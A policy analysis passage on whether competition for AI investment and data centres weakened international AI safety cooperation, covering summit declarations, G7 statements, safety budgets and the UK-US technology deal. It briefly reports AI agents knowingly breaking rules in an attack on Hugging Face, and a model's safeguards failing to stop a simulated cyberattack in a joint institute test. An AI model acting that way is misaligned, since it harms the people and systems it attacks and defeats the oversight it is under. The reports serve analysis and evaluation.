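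Talk of an AI race may also have weakened supporters of safety in China. The US government published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, shortly before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant at the conference said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the kind of damage Rendall and colleagues fear, although one participant's remark doesn't show that Chinese policy changed.

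They don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, so they urge the United States to avoid provoking it. Even open rivals can sometimes cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Each could detect most violations with its own equipment, but violations of an AI agreement would be much harder to detect that way.

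### A clear lead and a say over the rules

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also fear a close race but draw a different conclusion. They argue that a tighter race will put more pressure on democracies to cut corners, so a clear democratic lead would leave more room for oversight. Armstrong's model supports this, since a leader's safety rises with its lead when capabilities are public. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to cause an AI catastrophe because they suppress bad news, as the Soviet Union did before and after Chernobyl.

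The United States has a large lead in computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, against 14% in China. Its lead in models is smaller. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that Chinese companies tend to trail by only months, at a fraction of the cost, and that neither country is likely to gain a lasting advantage. If the United States tried to widen its lead, China could also speed up, leaving both countries less time for safety.

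The Carnegie paper also predicts that countries that host computing power will have more say over safety rules, partly because a company that has spent billions on a site can't easily leave. It compares computing power to oil, and suggests that a group of countries with even a few percent of the world's supply could have influence if it could credibly threaten to switch that supply off. But a government has to agree the terms while several countries are bidding for the same site, which is when its bargaining power is weakest.

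In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed making access to chips a reward for cooperation. Companies would need to accept safety oversight before they could gather enough chips to train a frontier model. An international agency would check each country's rules, and countries without approved rules couldn't import the most advanced chips. Governments that wanted data centres would have a strong reason to join a safety agreement.

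The proposal is plausible because many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide. However, the United States and its allies would have to use their control for safety. They could instead ask for investment, military cooperation or distance from China, and a country that wants chips badly enough might agree without promising anything about safety.

### Whether there is a race

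Ó hÉigeartaigh, who criticised the Paris summit, has long argued that calling AI development a race is dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017), he and Cave looked for other descriptions that might encourage collaboration. He says in a later passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

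An article in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors gives evidence for this from China. The government's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including its initial public offering, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

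That is good evidence about the government's priorities, but some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The government could also decide to support such a project later. Späth and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree about China and the United States, but both think the word "race" misleads other countries.

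AI companies have benefited from the idea of an arms race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete, according to the *New Yorker*. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute argues that talk of an arms race can also win American companies support from many other governments.

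Companies might have opposed such rules even if no government cared where data centres were built. Lobbying could therefore weaken safety cooperation independently of the race, as well as being one way in which the race weakens it. Even if there is no race, ministers on both sides may refuse to cooperate because they believe there is one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays from a Cambridge University project that warn the idea of a race could become self-fulfilling.

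### Growth first

The American administration argues that the United States should win by building and spreading AI quickly. Its Action Plan contains more than 90 federal actions, according to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*. They include removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data centre construction and using more AI in government. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's.

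The case for rapid, widespread use of AI is serious. AI can't cure diseases or make people richer until they use it, so delay does harm even if nobody sees it. Wide use can also reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. If other countries adopt American systems, the United States gains influence over safety standards as well as income. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the "real threat to AI safety" is letting another country set the global standard. On this view, American investment contributes to safety.

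The case is strongest if dangerous AI is still far away. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said that events had effectively proved it wrong. But AI can cause serious problems before AGI arrives. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that some systems already break rules knowingly. American technology also can't spread high safety standards abroad unless the United States sets them at home. If the government mainly removes rules, other countries may import systems with fewer checks.

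### Five routes and how to test them

Competition could weaken cooperation in several ways, but its effects needn't all be in the same direction. For example, a government might talk less about safety while giving its AI safety institute more money.

| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: leaders and officials spend their time on investment instead of safety | Investment deals replace safety work on agendas, and officials who move to them have no successors | Technical work continues at the same pace after speeches change | A new government has different priorities |
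| Money: spending on infrastructure leaves less for safety | A government cuts its institute or its share of joint work to pay for AI projects | Budgets for both grow, or safety budgets fall only as part of general cuts | Weak public finances |
| Staff: national AI projects take specialists from institutes | People leave for these projects and their posts stay empty | People leave for other reasons, or the institute replaces them | High company pay, personal reasons or political appointments |
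| Bargaining: a government gives up a safety commitment to win a data centre or chips | An investor or supplier asks for the change and the government makes it as part of the deal | The deal concerns only power, land and tax, or adds safety conditions | Lobbying against rules that companies would have opposed anyway |
| Blocs: countries cooperate only with those in the same chip and investment partnerships | A country stops sharing safety work with a former partner after joining a bloc | Members keep working with outsiders, or the bloc starts safety work that nobody did before | Military rivalry that began before the contest for data centres |

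The departures described in the previous section are little evidence for the staff route so far, because most had other known causes. The bloc route is harder to judge. The democratic coalition that Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend would do joint safety research and share standards for reporting incidents. The coalition could improve cooperation among its members while making an agreement with China less likely, and counting joint projects alone would not capture the second effect.

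When and where cooperation changes can help separate the possible causes. If competition for investment is responsible, cooperation should fall most in the countries that compete hardest, and only after they start competing. If the change of government in Washington is responsible, the fall should begin in early 2025 and be greatest in the United States and in work that needs its agreement. If lobbying is responsible, it should mostly weaken binding rules, while voluntary testing survives. If investment and safety support each other, the countries that build most should also strengthen their AI safety institutes.

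These causes are hard to separate in the United States. France and India may be better test cases, because both have competed hard for investment under leaders who were already in office in 2023.

The type of work that stops can also indicate why cooperation weakened. The two-state example suggests that competition for money would first reduce expensive joint projects and spare cheap work that benefits the country paying for it. If governments also stopped sharing test methods, which costs them very little, hostility between them would be a more likely cause than a shortage of money.

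## What summit statements and public budgets show

Joint summit statements should show whether governments have turned their attention from safety to investment, and public budgets should show whether they have moved money from safety to infrastructure. The statements changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. Budgets are harder to compare, but Britain kept funding its safety institute while its spending on AI computers fell and then rose again.

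### How often governments mention safety

The table shows how often certain words appear in seven statements on AI that governments agreed. Four come from the G7, a group of rich democracies made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. The first column counts only the word "safety", while the others include related words such as "risks", "reskilling" and "computing". A plus sign means "at least".

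| Statement | Safety | Risk | Investment | Energy | Skills | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders, October 2023 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 12 | 15+ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G7 leaders, June 2024 (AI section) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| G7 leaders, June 2025 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
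| G7 digital ministers, May 2026 | 4 | 10+ | 1 | 17 | 2 | 2 |

Mentions of risk fell from at least 15 in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) to none in the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The Seoul leaders' declaration uses "safety" eight times, about as often for its length as the Bletchley declaration, which is nearly twice as long. The word later disappeared from the summit declarations.

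The G7's 2025 statement never uses the word "safety", as Kraus (2025) pointed out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. The New Delhi declaration uses neither "safety" nor "risk", as CEPA, a Washington think tank, found.

The AI section of the G7 leaders' 2024 communiqué doesn't contain the word "safety" either, and the G7 (2023) statement uses it only in the name of the British summit, so the 2025 omission is less striking than it sounds. In both years the leaders promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. In the G7 (2025) statement they promised "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI instead, and "safe" appeared only in the title of an earlier plan. They also mentioned risk once instead of five times, and only in connection with developing countries' fears of disruption and exclusion.

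Word counts are a poor guide to how much leaders care about investment. The New Delhi declaration never mentions it, yet Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost from the same event. Leaders announce deals on stage, while diplomats negotiate declarations separately. Some mentions of energy are not about the contest for data centres, since G7 leaders also worried about the strain AI puts on electricity grids.

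### What the four summits promised

At Bletchley Park, the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, whether deliberate or unintentional. They said the companies developing it had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and base policies on it. Even at this first summit, they also supported a "pro-innovation" approach and help for developing countries.

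In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union (EU) described the dangers in more detail, including models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The same statement, in the collection published by the Australian Government, also covers investment, workforce training and the environmental impact of data centres. By May 2024, the summit texts therefore included economic aims but still addressed safety.

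The Paris summit broke that pattern. The signatories credited the earlier summits with progress on AI safety and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. But Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, found no substantial safety commitments in the final statement, even though the first full International AI Safety Report had just come out. The signatories also didn't follow up on the ministers' plan for risk thresholds in the statement.

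The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. According to Torchio, the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, to AI's environmental impact and to a role for the United Nations (UN). Vice-President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his summit speech. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the initiative was not in the national interest. Britain's more specific complaint was that the text did too little on security, so the two refusals aren't evidence of a shared retreat from safety.

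Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. It left out existential risk and the UN, and covered the environment only in terms of energy efficiency and AI's demands on natural resources. Almost everything the American delegation had opposed in Paris was missing. This suggests the drafters wanted a text the United States could sign, although India also had its own reasons to emphasise growth.

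The words "safety" and "risk" were already absent from the New Delhi declaration nine days before the summit adopted it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft dated 10 February, which contains neither word and is almost identical to the final version. If governments argued about the two words, they did so before that draft.

The declaration does have a passage on "secure and trusted AI", in which the governments recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures by industry. They also welcome a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice that any country can use. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. Companies made two further pledges at the summit, the first of which was to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's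 *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

### The G7 drops risk, then returns to it

The G7 is a useful comparison because the same seven countries negotiate its statements every year. In 2023 its leaders endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Kraus notes that the code covers tests for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. The next year the leaders promised to coordinate their AI institutes more closely to reach a shared understanding of how to manage risk.

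The 2025 statement is about using AI to increase prosperity. The leaders promised to help small companies get access to computing power, to exchange skilled workers and to draw up a plan for AI's energy needs. The statement therefore covers all three subjects of national competition, but mostly as areas for cooperation. It deals much more with how businesses such as bakeries and engineering firms can adopt AI than with where companies build gigawatt data centres. This is more consistent with a general shift towards promoting growth than with countries trying to outbid each other.

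Kraus found similar changes at other meetings. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, companies signed an accord to limit AI's risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and nobody tried to replace it at the 2025 conference. NATO's 2025 summit produced a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need and to accept some risk in buying them. Military rivalry explains the NATO plan better than the contest for data centres does.

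The G7's texts addressed risk again in May 2026, when its digital ministers warned that criminals and other malicious users might use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They also planned to discuss with the network of AI institutes how to make risk assessments easier to compare. The ministers called all this "secure AI" and used "safety" only when writing about children. Yet the British government's web page for the G7 (2026) declaration lists these commitments under "AI safety". A government can evidently continue safety work under another name, or use the old name at home and a different one abroad.

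When the G7 leaders met in Évian that June, they asked finance ministers and central bankers to study the risks and opportunities of AI, citing the rapid progress of frontier models (*Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth*, 2026). They also asked the group's cyber experts to share more information. Most of what they agreed on AI safety, however, concerned children. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes their support for "impartial evaluations and common standards" as an example of cooperation on AI models, but in the leaders' own text those evaluations are meant to measure the effect on minors' safety. Tanner and colleagues also found that the leaders' statements no longer referred to the process behind the 2023 code of conduct.

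CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that energy was a sticking point between the United States and the other G7 members, and that the group settled on wording that covered only how much energy AI uses. American objections therefore affected the G7's wording on the environment as well as on safety.

Risk returned to the agenda once ministers saw the models as a threat to security, even though Donald Trump was still president in May 2026 and countries were competing for data centres harder than they had been a year earlier. This is important evidence that, if competition does crowd out discussion of risk, a new danger can bring it back.

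*Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future* (Davies, 2024) found that digital matters took up only 2% of the G7's communiqués from 1975 to 2023. Bitter counted the commitments in leaders' declarations and found that the digital share had risen at every summit since 2009, reaching 47% in 2025. It fell in 2026, partly because the leaders made more commitments overall and had wars and economic problems to deal with. The two percentages aren't comparable, since Davies measured text and Bitter counted commitments, and neither separates safety from the rest of digital policy. But Bitter's count rules out a loss of interest in technology as the reason the leaders stopped writing about most of its dangers in their 2025 statement.

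### What governments asked the United Nations for

Before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the UN asked governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for their priorities. Its questionnaire listed themes including safe, secure and trustworthy AI; capacity-building; human rights; and transparency and human oversight. Respondents could choose up to four, as the OECD's submission (2026) shows.

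In the written replies, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, human oversight and AI's social, economic and cultural effects also ranked highly, according to IT-Online. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

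This ranking doesn't prove that governments care about growth while everyone else cares about safety. A government that chose capacity-building could also choose safety as one of its other three themes, and the ranking doesn't show how close the results were. The respondents also volunteered, and campaigners who worry about AI are more likely to write to the UN than people who aren't worried, whereas a ministry may reply as a matter of routine.

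The result probably reflects the number of poorer countries in the UN more than the contest for investment. In UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's co-chairs describe lasting divides in computing power, data, skills and infrastructure, which affect who can develop AI and who can govern it. A country with hardly any AI chips wants access to some, and isn't competing to host gigawatt-scale data centres. There was no similar survey in 2023, so the consultation can't show that governments' priorities have changed.

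### Why the tone changed

Kraus considers the new American administration a major cause. The Biden administration had led much of the early work. It introduced the first major UN resolution on AI, and Ben Buchanan, its AI adviser, said the G7's code of conduct built heavily on promises companies had made to the White House. The Trump administration complains in its AI Action Plan that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations". In June 2026 the United States persuaded 34 other countries to sign a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

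Kraus gives several reasons for the administration's attitude. Some Republicans regard "AI safety" as another name for left-wing policies on race, gender and misinformation. The administration also sees many foreign technology rules as attacks on American companies, and has threatened tariffs in response to some. Other leaders who want to avoid a quarrel may therefore keep quiet about safety even if their views haven't changed.

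The timing of the G7's change supports Kraus's account of cautious allies. The G7 had the same members in 2024 and 2025, so the entry of poorer countries can't explain why mentions of risk nearly disappeared. The change of host from Italy to Canada may have contributed, since hosts strongly influence the agenda. But the 2025 statement left out most of what the American government disliked, and Kraus's account plausibly explains why.

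France changed its position on AI regulation well before Trump's election. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. The three governments argued for self-regulation so that European companies could compete in the "global race of AI". In the eighteen months or so between the two positions, ChatGPT appeared and the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, warned that the costs of complying with the law could kill the company.

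This is the best evidence in Kraus's account that national competition weakened a government's support for safety rules. France had also begun planning its AI Action Summit before the American election, so investment would probably have been prominent at the Paris meeting whoever won. However, in 2023 France was protecting a company that builds models, and the contest for data centres came later. Lobbying was also tied to national competition. Mistral's warning carried weight because ministers wanted a French competitor to OpenAI, and Mistral's existence strengthened that ambition.

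Much richer companies lobbied too, and their case became easier to make as AI turned profitable. Kraus cites Ipsos polls in which optimism about AI products rose by ten percentage points in France and Germany between 2022 and 2024. Governments may have seen more benefits and fewer disasters than they expected in 2023.

*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) suggests that rapid AI progress led governments to compete for its benefits and neglect joint work. That may have been true in 2025, but a year later the G7 cited faster progress as one reason for paying attention to risk again, so progress alone doesn't push governments in one direction.

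The entry of poorer countries matters most in New Delhi. India's official text lists 87 countries as endorsing the declaration, 61 of which were not at Bletchley Park. Many want affordable access to AI above all, and the declaration's promises on shared resources, reskilling and scientific networks address that. But Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia took part at Bletchley and agreed to a text that mentions risk throughout, so poorer countries evidently don't insist on leaving the word out. The rich countries that wrote about catastrophe in 2023 also signed in New Delhi and could have asked for a sentence about it.

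The US government is therefore the most likely reason that the 2025 G7 statement does not mention risk, and perhaps the reason that the New Delhi declaration does not either. France's industrial ambitions had already changed the Paris summit, and the needs of poorer countries explain much of what is in the New Delhi declaration. Competition between countries contributed to these outcomes, particularly in France, but the texts do not link any missing safety commitment to a bid for a particular data centre.

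### A wider agreement with less in it

News reports put the number of New Delhi signatories at 91. CEPA calls them countries, but Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* explains that the total includes international organisations. India's official text lists 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund, for a total of 89. The list includes the United States, China and Russia.

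The extra signatures add little for frontier AI. The United States, China, Britain and France, where the best-known developers of frontier models are based, had already signed at Bletchley Park. Few of the 61 newcomers have companies that could build such models. In exchange for their support, the summit series dropped its statement that frontier developers have a special responsibility for testing, and all reference to catastrophic harm. CEPA notes that the new text sets no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

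The loss is smaller than it may seem because the Bletchley declaration wasn't binding either. The declaration was useful because officials who wanted money for a testing team could cite a text the prime minister had signed, and foreign colleagues could ask what had come of it. The Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds helped in the same way by giving officials a subject and a date. A promise to "take note" of voluntary principles gives them very little to follow up.

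Kraus points out that rules written too early may not fit later technology, which is a reasonable argument for waiting. For example, a law that requires one round of tests before release may not be enough if later models keep changing after release. But countries can agree to study a danger together without agreeing on rules. If they wait for an emergency, they will have no institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency to turn to and no tested way of checking whether others keep their promises.

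Wide agreements can still help, because AI causes harm where people use it, including in many countries that will never train a frontier model. A health ministry in Fiji or Senegal could use a free collection of tests before buying a medical chatbot. The Trusted AI Commons may help such countries more than another warning about biological weapons would. Its value depends on whether governments with experienced testers contribute to it, and the declaration doesn't oblige them to.

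### Public money for computers and for safety

Governments rarely publish separate figures for AI infrastructure and safety, and their definitions of those terms vary. Three early programmes allow a rough comparison. The figures come from Britain's March 2023 budget and the taskforce the government announced soon afterwards, Canada's 2024 budget, and the programme India's cabinet approved in March 2024.

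| Programme | For computing | For safety | Safety's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | £900 million | £100 million | 10% |
| Canada, 2024 | C$2 billion | C$50 million | 2.4% |
| India, 2024 | ₹45.6 billion | ₹205 million | 0.4% |

India budgeted about $2.5 million for AI safety, compared with roughly $550 million for computing. The safety funding also covers subjects such as bias and privacy, so the amount for frontier risks is even smaller. In Canada and India, though, the same package funded both safety and computing. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, during its drive for more chips. These governments had hardly any safety budget beforehand, so they didn't pay for infrastructure by cutting safety spending.

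The British government first presented its £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce as a way to build the country's own capability in advanced AI and encourage businesses to adopt it. Within months the taskforce had turned to safety research, and it later became the AI Safety Institute, as Kraus recounts. Ministers had justified the money partly by national competition, but it ended up funding safety research.

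Later budget decisions also count against crowding out, because the computing budget was less secure than the safety institute's from 2024 to 2026. In August 2024 a new government short of money shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, but kept the safety institute. It revived the supercomputer in June 2025 with up to £750 million, and by then the institute had about £66 million a year. The chancellor's 2026 AI package gave the institute more money along with new spending on growth.

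The same comparison would be misleading for the United States, the EU and Japan. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, but private companies pay for almost all American AI data centres, and governments help mainly through tax breaks and permits. The EU had committed about €1 billion to its gigafactories by mid-2026. Its AI Office tests models, but it also enforces the AI Act and promotes European AI, so its budget can't be counted as safety spending. Japan offered five companies up to ¥72.5 billion in 2024 to build AI computers, while its safety institute is part of a larger public agency and depends on several ministries.

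### Why a small share proves little

AI data centres cost far more than staff. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, Britain's £100 million would pay for about 3 MW of data centre capacity, less than a three-hundredth of the New Carlisle site. The same sum could employ several hundred specialists for a year. A government might therefore spend as much on safety as it usefully could, and that would still be only a few percent of its total AI spending.

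Safety's share of spending can also fall while the amount grows. If a government raises spending on computers from 90 million to 980 million and on safety from 10 million to 20 million, safety's share drops from 10% to 2% even though its budget doubles. The drop doesn't show whether safety would have received more without the spending on computers, which is the relevant question.

For data centre subsidies to displace AI safety funding, both must also come from the same budget. In the Carnegie model, typical American state tax incentives are worth $338 million to a single 100 MW data centre over its life, about 34 times what Congress set aside for the national institute in 2024. But if Ohio cancelled its tax breaks, the money would stay with the state rather than go to the institute. Government cuts and the change of administration explain the American institute's loss of staff in 2025 more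 directly than the cost of data centres does.

Evidence that computing projects crowd out safety testing would be easier to find inside a single ministry. Officials might reject a request for more testers in the year they approve a computing cluster, and record that they could afford only one. Such decisions seldom become public, so testing can lose out on money even when its budget is stable. Britain's institute, for example, might have grown faster if ministers had not also wanted a supercomputer.

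The institute might also have had fewer chips. Britain had promised it priority access to the country's public AI computers when setting it up, because testing a large model takes a lot of computing power. Part of the £900 million in the table was therefore also money for safety. When the government shelved its computing projects in 2024, it delayed machines that its own safety researchers could have used.

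## How investment deals affect regulation and safety cooperation

A government that promises lighter rules in return for data centres or chips can weaken cooperation on safety even if it keeps funding its safety institute. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States is a good test case because it covers both data centres and the two countries' AI institutes. The United States suspended the agreement within three months of signing it, but the reported disputes were about food standards, taxes and digital rules. The institutes later published a joint test of a Chinese model.

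### Data centres and AI testers in one memorandum

Donald Trump and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. The AI section of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* lists eight areas for joint work, including building secure AI infrastructure, training workers, promoting "pro-innovation" policy, and exporting chips, data centres and models. The last of the eight is a partnership between America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Other sections cover quantum computing and nuclear power.

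The institutes had been partners since 2024, when the two governments agreed to develop tests for the most advanced models together, share information and exchange staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The new memorandum gives the institutes similar tasks but describes their shared mission as "secure AI innovation". The word "safety" appears in it only once, in the section on nuclear power. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The US government disliked the language of AI safety, but it endorsed much of the same work under another description.

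Unusually, the memorandum also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement whose general terms the two countries announced in May 2025. Under that agreement, the United States would, for example, charge a lower tariff on the first 100,000 British cars each year, and Britain would let in 13,000 tonnes of American beef duty-free, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2026). A trade dispute over beef could therefore delay a staff exchange between AI testers.

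However, the memorandum leaves existing agreements unchanged, so the 2024 partnership could continue even if the trade talks failed. It also contains no specific promise to weaken AI rules, and *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that it does not commit either government to specific changes in law or policy. Its aim of "pro-innovation" policy could still encourage a minister to drop a safety law.

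In October 2025 the United States signed memoranda with Japan and South Korea that are similar to Britain's and also cover cooperation between AI institutes.

### The £31 billion of pledges

American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal. TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold* gives the two largest pledges as £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google, together 87% of the total. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the full £31 billion would pay for slightly less than one gigawatt of data centre capacity. The real figure would be well below that, because about half of Microsoft's money was for running its British operations rather than for new buildings and equipment.

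*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that companies have since abandoned some of the pledges. High electricity prices and delays in securing power caused the best-known setbacks, at OpenAI and Microsoft, and weaker AI rules would not have solved these problems. If British ministers did hold back safety legislation to please these investors, they got less investment in return than the companies had announced.

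### The suspension

The United States stopped implementing the technology deal in the second week of December 2025. British officials confirmed the pause on 16 December (BISI, *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said work could resume once Britain had made "substantial progress" on its trade commitments (Felix, *US pauses UK Tech Prosperity Deal as trade frictions resurface*, 2026). He cited Section III of the memorandum, which contains the trade condition (China Daily, *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain*, 2025).

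The American complaints listed by China Daily, BISI and the Congressional Research Service do not include safety tests for AI models. China Daily lists digital regulation, food standards and rules on industrial goods. "Digital regulation" could include AI rules, but Britain had no law on frontier models for the Americans to object to. BISI considers Britain's tax on digital services the most contentious issue, while the Congressional Research Service gives more weight to food regulations. Kirkwood thinks the Online Safety Act, which makes websites deal with illegal and harmful content, may be even more contentious than the tax.

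British ministers avoided saying what the suspension meant for AI. In December a member of the House of Lords asked how it would affect joint work on AI. Baroness Lloyd's reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), gave recent progress in quantum research and fusion as examples of cooperation but none in AI. Asked directly in January 2026 whether the deal was suspended, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, neither confirmed nor denied it in a written answer, and said the government looked forward to resuming work.

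Talks restarted in February 2026, but reportedly only cooperation on civil nuclear technology resumed. In late October, Kirkwood still described the revival as partial, with no agreement on digital taxes or online safety. Washington had been willing to risk the whole technology deal, including the part about AI institutes, to get trade concessions, and it could do this without opposing safety testing.

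### Whether the institutes stopped working together

On 23 July 2026 the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of how well a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI could carry out cyberattacks. In the first test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never gained full control of a target, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

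The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company might be harder to attack.

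The institutes released these results a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and a few days before the model was due to become available for download. They worked quickly on a serious danger while most of the technology deal was stalled. This shows that the partnership was active by July, although it doesn't establish that work had continued without a break since December. The choice of a Chinese model may also matter, because American officials have an obvious interest in knowing how capable Chinese models are. This kind of joint work is therefore the least likely to suffer from rivalry with China.

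Two months later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners.

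The request became public on 24 September, two days after *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) was published. Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister in July. The US was thus restricting Britain's AI safety tests while the two governments extended their military cooperation on AI. By 11 October the White House had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report quoted in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

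This request threatened safety cooperation more directly than the suspended deal did, because an institute can't test a model before release if the developer won't share it. But the official cited national security as the reason. Britain and the United States were also arguing about digital taxes, so ministers may have wondered whether the request was connected to that dispute. There is no public evidence that Washington asked for anything in return for restoring access.

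### Have governments softened their rules to win investment?

A government may delay a safety law in exchange for investment or for other reasons, and the delay alone doesn't show which. Canada's decision to drop its digital services tax is a useful comparison because the demand, the concession and the connection between them were all public.

| Decision | Stated reason | Reported pressure | Proof of a bargain |
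|---|---|---|---|
| Canada drops its digital services tax, June 2025 | To resume trade talks | Trump had broken off the talks over the tax | The Canadian government itself made the connection |
| Britain delays its AI bill from 2025 | Ministers want to refine the bill, and later to widen it | A wish to stay close to Trump and attract AI companies | Anonymous accounts of ministers' thinking, but no known deal |
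| The EU defers duties for high-risk AI by 16 months | Technical standards are late | Lobbying by companies and the American government | No published agreement |

### Britain's missing AI bill

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Ministers first planned a short bill that would require those companies to let the AI Security Institute test their models, according to the Guardian. In February 2025 the newspaper reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration, and that they worried regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government said it was still refining its proposals. It later considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which was politically difficult for other reasons.

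This is better evidence for the bargaining route than anything in the technology deal itself, because American politics and investment both appear in the same report. But the sources were anonymous, and they described what ministers hoped to achieve, not a demand ministers had accepted. A government can also drop a bill before anyone asks, because it expects trouble, and this might do as much harm as a formal bargain without leaving any evidence.

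Technology companies also had their own reasons to want lighter rules. Project DISCO, a publication of an American technology trade association, argued that a digital trade deal with Britain should include a "do-no-harm approach" to regulation, and that Britain should base fines on companies' British sales instead of their worldwide sales. American firms would want these changes whether or not Britain was competing with France for data centres, so lobbying is a plausible alternative explanation for the delay.

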